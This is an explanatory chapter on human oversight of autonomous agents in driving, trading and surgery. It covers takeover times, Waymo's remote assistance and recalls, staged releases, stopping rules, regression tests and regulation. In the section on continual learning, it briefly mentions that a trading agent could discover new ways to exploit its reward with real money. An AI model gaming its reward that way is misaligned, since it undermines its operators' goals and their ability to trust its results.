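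Measured takeover times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, in which the average time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly if a side task demands thought. Times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, where much of the research takes place. Averages don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most for safety. If one driver in twenty takes six seconds, that driver's car, moving at 20 meters per second, travels 120 meters before anyone controls it.

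Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found in real-vehicle tests that one car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. The paper puts the average reaction time at about 2.72 seconds, so a driver who relied on the warning would take control about two seconds after leaving the lane.

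*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers start many Level 2 takeovers without any request from the car. It also points out that a fast takeover is not necessarily safe, because the driver may not yet understand the situation. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second can still swerve into the next lane without looking.

These times hold only if the supervisor is paying attention, which is hard to sustain when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 meters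 away, but did not correctly identify her or predict her path. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, who was behind the wheel to intervene in such cases, had been looking at a phone. They also blamed Uber's weak oversight of its safety drivers.

A more reliable agent can make its supervisor less attentive, which can cancel out the safety gain. Suppose a car's agent needs intervention once every 10,000 km and the supervisor misses one in ten of these cases. The car then has an uncorrected failure every 100,000 km. If the next version needs intervention only once every 50,000 km, but the supervisor has grown so used to good driving that they miss half the cases, the rate of uncorrected failures stays the same. A camera that tracks the supervisor's eyes helps, though it can't detect someone who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

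### Remote help for robotaxis

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its software has to handle emergencies alone, and remote staff can help only with problems that can wait. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The driving software sends them a specific question and can use or reject their answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Only a US-based team that deals with crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by late November. Waymo would need about 105 assistants on duty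 to keep the same ratio.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies in 2026, found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. Average one-way connection delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, though Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. At 10 mph a car moves 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver reacts to a scene that is already out of date. The delay matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for advice. If the connection fails, the cars typically pull over. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders cannot calculate how many assistants a fleet requires.

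The companies also told the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo car followed wrong advice in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Its software then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

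The senator's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driver's license contributed. Neither seems likely, because the assistant worked in Michigan and the car was standing still. A more basic problem is how much weight the software should give to a one-word answer. Suppose it had estimated a 90% chance that the bus's signals were active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

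$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx 16\%$$

That is far too high for driving past a bus while children board. The software could stay stopped and send the question to a second assistant, which would take only a few seconds.

Remote help is more useful after an incident. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

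### When a whole fleet needs help

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an assistant for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. The company eventually paused its service and told the cars to park.

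The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Some made-up request rates show how the backlog forms. If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute. Seventy assistants who need 30 seconds per answer can handle 140 a minute, well above that rate. But if a blackout makes 1,500 cars send a request at once, the last one waits almost 11 minutes, even if no other city needs help. When it moves on, it may reach another dark signal and join the queue again. Staffing that is sufficient when requests arrive independently can fall short in a blackout, which affects every car in the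 area at the same time.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote assistants who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can. The engineer Missy Cummings argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance.

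Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. This shortens the queue but also removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars don't need that check, because Waymo counted only the successful ones and did not publish how many needed confirmation. A company could also stop sending cars into an area as soon as the queue there starts to grow, so that fewer of them get stuck.

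### Two hands on one instrument

In shared control, the human acts all the time, so they don't have to take over after being idle. But the agent's movements have to suit the person's. In an October 2026 study of force-based shared control, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with either a fixed formula or a learning agent as the partner, then measured how well the finished policies worked with two real operators.

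The simulated instrument has to follow a straight path, go around a ball and return to the path. Sixty times a second, the policy receives six numbers, including the instrument's velocity and its distance from the ball, and outputs a force. The operator moves a stylus, and the system calculates the operator's force from how far the instrument lags behind it. The two forces then add up:

$$F_{\text{total}}=F_{\text{human}}+F_{\text{agent}}$$

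The operator and the agent can each apply at most 0.04 newtons in any one direction, so the operator can cancel the agent's push but cannot overpower it. In a real operation, the surgeon would need a higher limit than the agent or a switch to turn the agent off.

Zhang and colleagues compared three training methods. MADDPG and rMAPPO subtract penalties for danger from the reward, while the epigraph method sets a separate safety limit on the worst moment of a run. They used each method to train one policy with each of two kinds of partner, which produced six policies. Two operators then completed five runs with each policy.

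| Method and training partner | Successful runs | Average steps | Time in contact with the ball | Time with opposing forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, formula | 10 of 10 | 551 | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG, learning agent | 9 of 10 | 787 | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO, formula | 10 of 10 | 625 | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO, learning agent | 7 of 10 | 899 | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Epigraph, formula | 10 of 10 | 543 | 0% | 26% |
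| Epigraph, learning agent | 10 of 10 | 668 | 0% | 94% |

Two of the three policies trained with the formula touched the ball, but all their runs counted as successes because the instrument only had to reach its goal. In simulation, all three had avoided contact, so the danger appeared only with a human partner. The epigraph policy trained with the formula did best, with no contact and the least opposition between human and agent.

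This is a small pilot with ten runs per policy, and the same two people had also supplied the data used to adjust the stylus. The number of contacts varied so much between runs that a few bad runs may account for most of them. The study is less useful for ranking the methods than as a warning that a hospital should test shared control with its own surgeons and count every unwanted contact.

### When nobody can approve each order

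A market-making agent that sends 100 orders a second would need 200 people to approve them if each approval took two seconds, and prices would often have moved by then. In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued more generally that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). She was talking about payments as well as trading, and said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so her argument is partly a forecast. She did not call for removing people, but suggested that firms may need more sophisticated governance and clearer accountability.

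When an agent acts fast, its supervisor's main job is to set limits that take effect automatically. Suppose an agent malfunctions and buys $200,000 of shares a second. A trader who needs 30 seconds to notice, understand and stop it will be left with $6 million of unwanted shares. If the firm can tolerate only $1 million, an automatic limit has to act within five seconds. Knight Capital's staff watched its positions grow for much longer than that. A trader does have time to watch and intervene when an execution agent spreads one order over several hours.

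A stop switch at one firm doesn't help if many firms' agents sell at the same time. Breeden therefore raises the possibility of controls that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Stock exchanges already have similar controls. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally halts trading for 15 minutes. But such a halt starts only after prices have fallen, and it doesn't identify the agents responsible.

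The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden says this work can also explore whether market-wide switches are needed. The simulated traders use large language models, so the results may not apply to policies that learned from reward.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concerns from a panel of industry members and academics that agents may act too quickly for circuit breakers and stop switches to keep up, and that a switch could also shut down something essential, such as payments between banks. Some members asked whether AI creates new risks compared with ordinary trading algorithms, and others replied that AI is less predictable and operates at a larger scale. A market-wide halt would also leave every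 half-finished hedge open at once. Regulators would have to decide in advance which trades may continue and how the market would reopen.

### The case for a surgeon in control

The case for mandatory human control is much stronger in surgery. A surgeon is already in the room and treats one patient at a time, whereas someone supervising trading or driving may have thousands of orders or cars to watch. Mistakes such as cutting an artery can't be undone. The patient has also agreed to an operation by a particular person, who can explain what happened and take responsibility for it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites experts who argue that robots should adapt to a surgeon who stays in the loop, and that replacing the surgeon is the wrong goal.

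Lee and colleagues note that today's more autonomous surgical robots, at Levels 2 and 3, limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review the robot's plan and decide what it should carry out. They doubt that this will be enough for robots with greater autonomy, partly because tissue can tear before a surgeon reacts. A rule that a surgeon must be in control therefore has to come with automatic limits on force.

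Mandatory control also cannot mean approving every movement. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the laser then follows a programmed sequence under supervision. The surgeon can approve the sequence in advance because the program determines what the laser will do. A learned policy selects its movements during the operation, so approving the plan at the start guarantees much less.

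A sensible compromise is to require approval for each irreversible step. A surgical robot could move the camera or fetch gauze while the surgeon watches, but before closing a clip it would show where the clip will go and wait for confirmation. This adds a few seconds per clip. Trading firms could likewise require approval for rare, large decisions, such as raising an agent's position limit, and leave individual orders to automatic checks.

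### Judging a supervision plan

An evaluator can test a supervision plan by working through one dangerous event at a time with the people who would be on duty. The table gives three worked examples.

| | Driver, when another car cuts in | Trader, when an agent sells too fast | Surgeon, when held tissue starts to tear |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they see? | The other car, but not whether the software has detected it | The price and the shares left, but perhaps not the limits | The tissue surface, and the force only if there is a sensor |
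| How long do they have? | Two or three seconds | Seconds to minutes | A fraction of a second |
| What can they do? | Brake or steer | Cancel open orders, then finish by hand | Stop the pull and treat the injury |
| How can the team test them? | A surprise on a test track | An unannounced fault in a simulated market | A sudden tear in an animal organ |

The evaluator should compare the time a supervisor has to respond with the slowest responses in the tests, counting from when the danger begins, not when an alarm sounds. Tests of remote staff must also include a day when the whole fleet needs help at once. The trader needs a way to close positions as well as a stop button.

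Tests should come without notice and late in a shift, mixed with false alarms at the rate that people will meet in service.

If supervisors miss none of 60 surprise tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of such events. The team should repeat the tests every few months and after each major software update, because supervisors lose practice as the agent improves. If the slowest supervisors cannot respond in time to a situation, the team has to slow the agent down, add an automatic limit or remove that situation from the operating domain.

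## Releasing, monitoring and correcting the agent

Even after thorough testing, a team knows little about failures that happen once in a million decisions. Some will appear only after deployment, so the first release should be small enough that a failure does little harm.

### A small first release

Waymo expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The table shows a possible gradual release for each sector. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real team would derive its own from its list of unknowns.

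| | Driving | Trading | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Ten cars with safety drivers, on 30 km of streets, at up to 25 mph in dry daylight | $1 million of capital, orders up to $10,000, five heavily traded shares | Holding the gallbladder aside, for one surgical team, in patients without scarring |
| Evidence needed to expand | An intervention rate below a set limit | 400 orders with no sign of extra cost | 300 operations without a tear |
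| Next release | The same streets at night and in rain | Orders up to $100,000 | The same task in three hospitals |
| Stop at once | A collision the car caused, or passing a stopped school bus | A loss of $20,000 in a day, or an order that looks like spoofing | Any tear, or force above the limit |

The 400-order figure assumes that chance moves the price of each order by about 0.2%. The average over 400 orders then has a standard error of 0.01%, small enough to reveal an extra cost of 0.02%. The surgical figure comes from the rule of three. A hospital that does five suitable operations a week would need more than a year to reach that number, which is a good reason to involve several hospitals in the first stage if they can all supervise it equally well.

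Success at one stage is limited evidence of success at the next. A $10,000 order barely moves the price of a large company's shares, so it can't show how the market would react to a $1 million order. A car that doubles its speed needs about four times the braking distance. The team should change one condition at a time where it can, and treat each change as a new test.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

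A team that checks its results every week and expands the release as soon as they look good will eventually expand it because of a lucky week. It should write down its rules for expanding before the release, when nobody is under pressure to meet a launch date.

One suitable rule is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which allows the team to check as often as it likes. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate $q_0$ and an unacceptable one $q_1$. After $k$ failures in a distance $T$, it calculates

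$$\Lambda=k\,\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0}-(q_1-q_0)\,T$$

Each failure raises $\Lambda$, and each kilometer without one lowers it. To keep the chance of either wrong decision near 5%, the team stops the trial if $\Lambda$ rises above 2.94 and expands the trial if $\Lambda$ falls below −2.94.

Suppose one intervention per 10,000 km is acceptable and one per 2,500 km is not. The team can expand the release after about 9,800 km without an intervention, and each intervention adds about 4,600 km to that distance. Three interventions in the first 4,000 km end the trial. This test assumes that failures are independent, and it suits events that do limited harm. After the first torn artery or injured pedestrian, the release should stop until someone has found the cause.

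### The school bus recall

Waymo's recalls show how hard it is to correct a driving system in service. The company has not disclosed how much of its driving software was trained with reinforcement learning, so the recalls are evidence about how learned driving systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, not about a fault specific to reinforcement learning.

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that after a software release dated August 20, 2025, this feature began making some cars that had stopped for a school bus drive on while its lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report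 25E084*, 2025). The release had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and these cars now calculated that they were in the bus's way.

Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September. Its own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, but engineers didn't identify the cause until October. The company decided on an urgent fix on October 30, installed it between November 5 and 17, and decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 2. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

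A small trial would probably have missed this fault. The whole fleet received about one citation every four days over about 50 days. If 1% of the cars had received the new software first, and had met school buses as often as the rest, the company would have waited about 14 months for one citation. Limiting exposure also limits what a team can learn, so the team should send trial cars into the riskiest situations with a safety driver on board.

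Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the software fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by early December. Five of them came after Waymo sent a reassuring letter on November 5, according to a district letter quoted in School Bus Fleet. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) dates all 19 to after the update, which contradicts the district's letter. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software, but that can't explain the later cases, which brought the total to 23 by January (Education Week, 2026).

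At least one later case had a different cause. The NTSB described how a remote assistant gave a wrong answer in Austin on January 12, 2026. Waymo's fix could have completely removed the August fault without preventing this error. Engineers tend to test whether they have fixed the cause they found, but children's safety depends on the car staying stopped, whatever might make it move. A team should therefore track the outcome separately from whether the known fault is fixed.

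NHTSA opened an inquiry into the adequacy of the fix on November 6, 2026, and announced it three days later, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had happened after November 17, 2025, by which time every affected car had the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is fewer than the recall covered, perhaps because some cars have since left the fleet. In its original inquiry in October 2025, the agency had estimated 2,000.

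Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to Wilson. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and many violations never lead to a citation. The most useful figure would be violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus. If encounters double while violations stay the same, the software has improved, but the total number of violations doesn't show it.

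Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo also declined to suspend service in school districts while it gathered evidence. Districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked it to stay away when students were arriving or leaving. Their request was reasonable because the fault endangered children, the fix was still unproven, and a suspension of four hours a day on 180 school days would cover about 8% of the hours in a year.

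### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo started freeway rides in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The following spring, its cars began entering lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case on April 11 and five on April 19 in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved its information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards.

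Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

The 13 entries happened on just three days, since cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. A statistician should therefore count them as closer to three failures than 13. When one car enters a closed lane, the company can immediately direct the rest of the fleet away from that stretch, before it finds the cause, because other cars may repeat the mistake.

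Eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers. Citing the recall notice, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce such entries, but that three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones three days later.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, which ended driverless freeway driving in the state. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 on November 5 and one that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The three cars on November 5 are probably among the eight earlier cases, and are separate from the three on November 9. Before it allows driverless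 freeway trips again, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also paused these trips in its other markets, but continues freeway tests with people at the wheel.

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was still unfinished. The second covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. The second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

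| Recall filed | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Installed November 5–17, 2025, now under federal inquiry |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Installed June 16–29, 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway trips suspended, software unfinished |
| November 2026 | Traffic directed by hand | 4,488 | Installed by November 6, 2026 |

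At least one early report on the November recalls gave the June figure of 3,871 vehicles. Rivers's later count of 4,488 includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system.

Suspending freeway trips narrows the operating domain, which is usually the fastest safe correction because it needs no new policy. Waymo did something similar in the spring, when it found that a car on a fast road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20 while it worked on a permanent fix (NHTSA, 2026).

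### How the failures fit with the crash record

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter. In June, The Next Web reported the company's figures as one-thirteenth as many serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles, a reduction of about 92%. These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on finding human drivers who travel on similar roads. But the reductions are so large that a moderately unfair comparison would not remove them.

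The recalls are consistent with this record. A car can be much safer than a human driver on most trips but worse at closed ramps, which are too rare to change the average much. Crash figures also leave out cases where a car drives past a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn's 11 closed-lane cases, but that result is also compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per case.

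The people at risk are different too. A lower crash rate mostly benefits passengers and other traffic, while a car in a closed lane endangers the construction workers there. A regulator therefore has good reason to bar a company from the freeways even if its overall record is excellent.

### Why a fix can break something else

A programmer who changes one line of ordinary code can often tell which other functions use it. In a neural network, most parameters affect the response to many situations. Suppose one training step corrects the network's output $f$ in situation $x$. Its output in another situation $x'$ then changes by approximately

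$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,\ell'\,\bigl(\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell'$ is the slope of the training error at the old output, and $\nabla f$ lists how strongly each parameter affects the output. The product is zero if the outputs in the two situations depend on separate parameters, which is rare in a large network.

A very small network that decides how hard to brake might add 0.1 for a large vehicle and 0.3 for flashing red lights, where 1 means a full stop. It brakes at 0.4 for a school bus with its lights flashing, which is too weak, and at 0.1 for a parked delivery truck. If engineers retrain it only on school buses, both weights rise equally, to 0.4 and 0.6. The car now stops for the bus but also brakes at 0.4 for every parked truck, and a driver behind may run into it. Adding trucks to the training data leads to weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which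 are correct for both.

The same thing can happen between components. In Waymo's August release, a new prediction method disrupted an old, unchanged feature. It is unclear from the recall report whether the new method involved retraining, but the risk is similar. A correct component can start to cause harm when another component gives it different inputs.

### Regression tests and going back

A *regression test* checks that a new version still does what the old one did well. The team keeps a library of past failures, near misses and ordinary situations, and runs both versions on all of them. The team should also vary each situation, because a policy may learn to handle the exact recording of a failure but fail again if, for example, a bus is five meters further away.

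A new version can fail less often overall and still introduce new faults. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 80. The new version may have corrected 60 failures and introduced 40. Someone should review all 40 before release, since one new failure involving a child could outweigh many corrected cases of harsh braking. The library also needs many scenes of the most dangerous situations. If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 encounters with a school bus, a test with 100 such scenes has about a 90% chance of missing it.

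If a new version causes trouble in service, the team can restore the previous one. For this *rollback* to work, the team has to keep everything the old policy depended on, including its input processing, maps and safety filter settings. At Knight Capital, going back to older code made the 2012 failure worse, so a team should practice a rollback before it needs one.

Going back to the old version also brings back its faults, and the environment may have changed since that version last ran. A restored trading policy might take over positions larger than any it held in training, so a simple rule should reduce them first. A surgical team should switch versions only between operations. During a rollout, a company can keep the old version running on part of its car fleet, which makes it easier to compare the two versions and go back.

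### Should the agent keep learning in service?

A *frozen* policy stays the same until the team releases a new version, so it can't adapt if the environment changes in the meantime. A policy that keeps learning can adapt, but its earlier tests were run on a different version of the policy.

Even a small risk per update adds up. If a trading agent updates itself after each of 250 trading days, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year is 92%. The agent can also discover new ways to exploit its reward while handling real money. Competitors may deliberately feed it misleading experience, for example by letting it profit from a pattern until it trades heavily on it. If every car in a fleet learned separately, there would soon be thousands of policies to test.

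Most teams should collect data from the deployed agent, retrain it offline and run the full set of tests before releasing the new version. If the agent has to adapt faster, engineers can freeze the policy and let the agent estimate a few quantities within fixed limits, such as tire grip or the stiffness of a patient's tissue. The estimates can still be wrong, but the team can test the policy across the whole permitted range before release.

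Letting the agent keep learning after release is easiest to defend in trading, where markets change quickly and strict loss limits can contain a mistake. Even there, the firm should deploy each update only after it passes an automatic test. The case is weak in surgery, because whatever the agent learned from one patient would first be tested on the next.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The rules differ most in how they treat a new version of the software.

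| | Before release | When the software changes | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US robotaxis | No federal approval of the software, but California requires permits | No federal approval | A recall report within five working days of finding a safety defect |
| US trading | Brokers must have automatic limits on orders | Brokers must review their controls regularly | Brokers must promptly correct weak controls |
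| EU trading | Firms must test algorithms and set limits for their first use | Firms must test again before a substantial update | Monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds |
| US medical devices | FDA clearance or approval for most surgical robots | A new submission for significant changes, unless an authorized plan covers them | A report of deaths and serious injuries, normally within 30 days |
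| EU medical devices | Certification by an independent body for higher-risk devices | That body's approval for changes that could affect safety | A report of serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 for a death |

US vehicle law relies mainly on finding defects after release. As amended in June 2025, NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report serious crashes of automated cars within five days and many milder ones monthly. It does not require them to report traffic violations that cause no crash, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the first school bus inquiry, and the Austin school district found its cases with cameras on the buses. Requiring companies to also report serious traffic violations would give regulators earlier warning.

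After a recall, the company must send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones (NHTSA, 2026, letter on the June recall). Waymo argues that the recall process does not suit software that changes continually, according to Wilson. Notices to owners do serve little purpose when the company owns every car and has already updated it. But the public learned from the recall reports what the August release had changed, so any replacement for the process should keep that disclosure.

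In trading, the European Commission's 2017 regulation comes close to requiring a gradual release. Before using a new algorithm, a firm must limit how many instruments it trades and on how many venues, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it takes. Firms must also review and validate their systems every year. The main US rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with access to an exchange. It requires limits on the orders that reach the market and a yearly certification by the chief executive, but has no comparable requirement for each new algorithm.

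Britain also relies largely on general rules. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank of England was taking a wait-and-see approach. She pointed to its 2023 principles for managing banks' model risk, which apply to any technology but include factors relevant to AI. The Bank has also discussed overfitting, independent validation and continued monitoring with the risk officers of large firms.

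Medical device law deals with learning systems more directly than the rules for driving or trading do. The FDA can authorize a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what harm they could do. Once the plan is authorized, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan might let a manufacturer retrain a camera system for a new endoscope if the retrained system still finds blood vessels accurately on a fixed test set. It would not cover a change that lets the robot start cutting tissue.

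The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. If a high-risk system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment under the Act. These rules do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to follow the existing medical device rules, which require the body that certified a device to approve any change that could affect its safety or performance.
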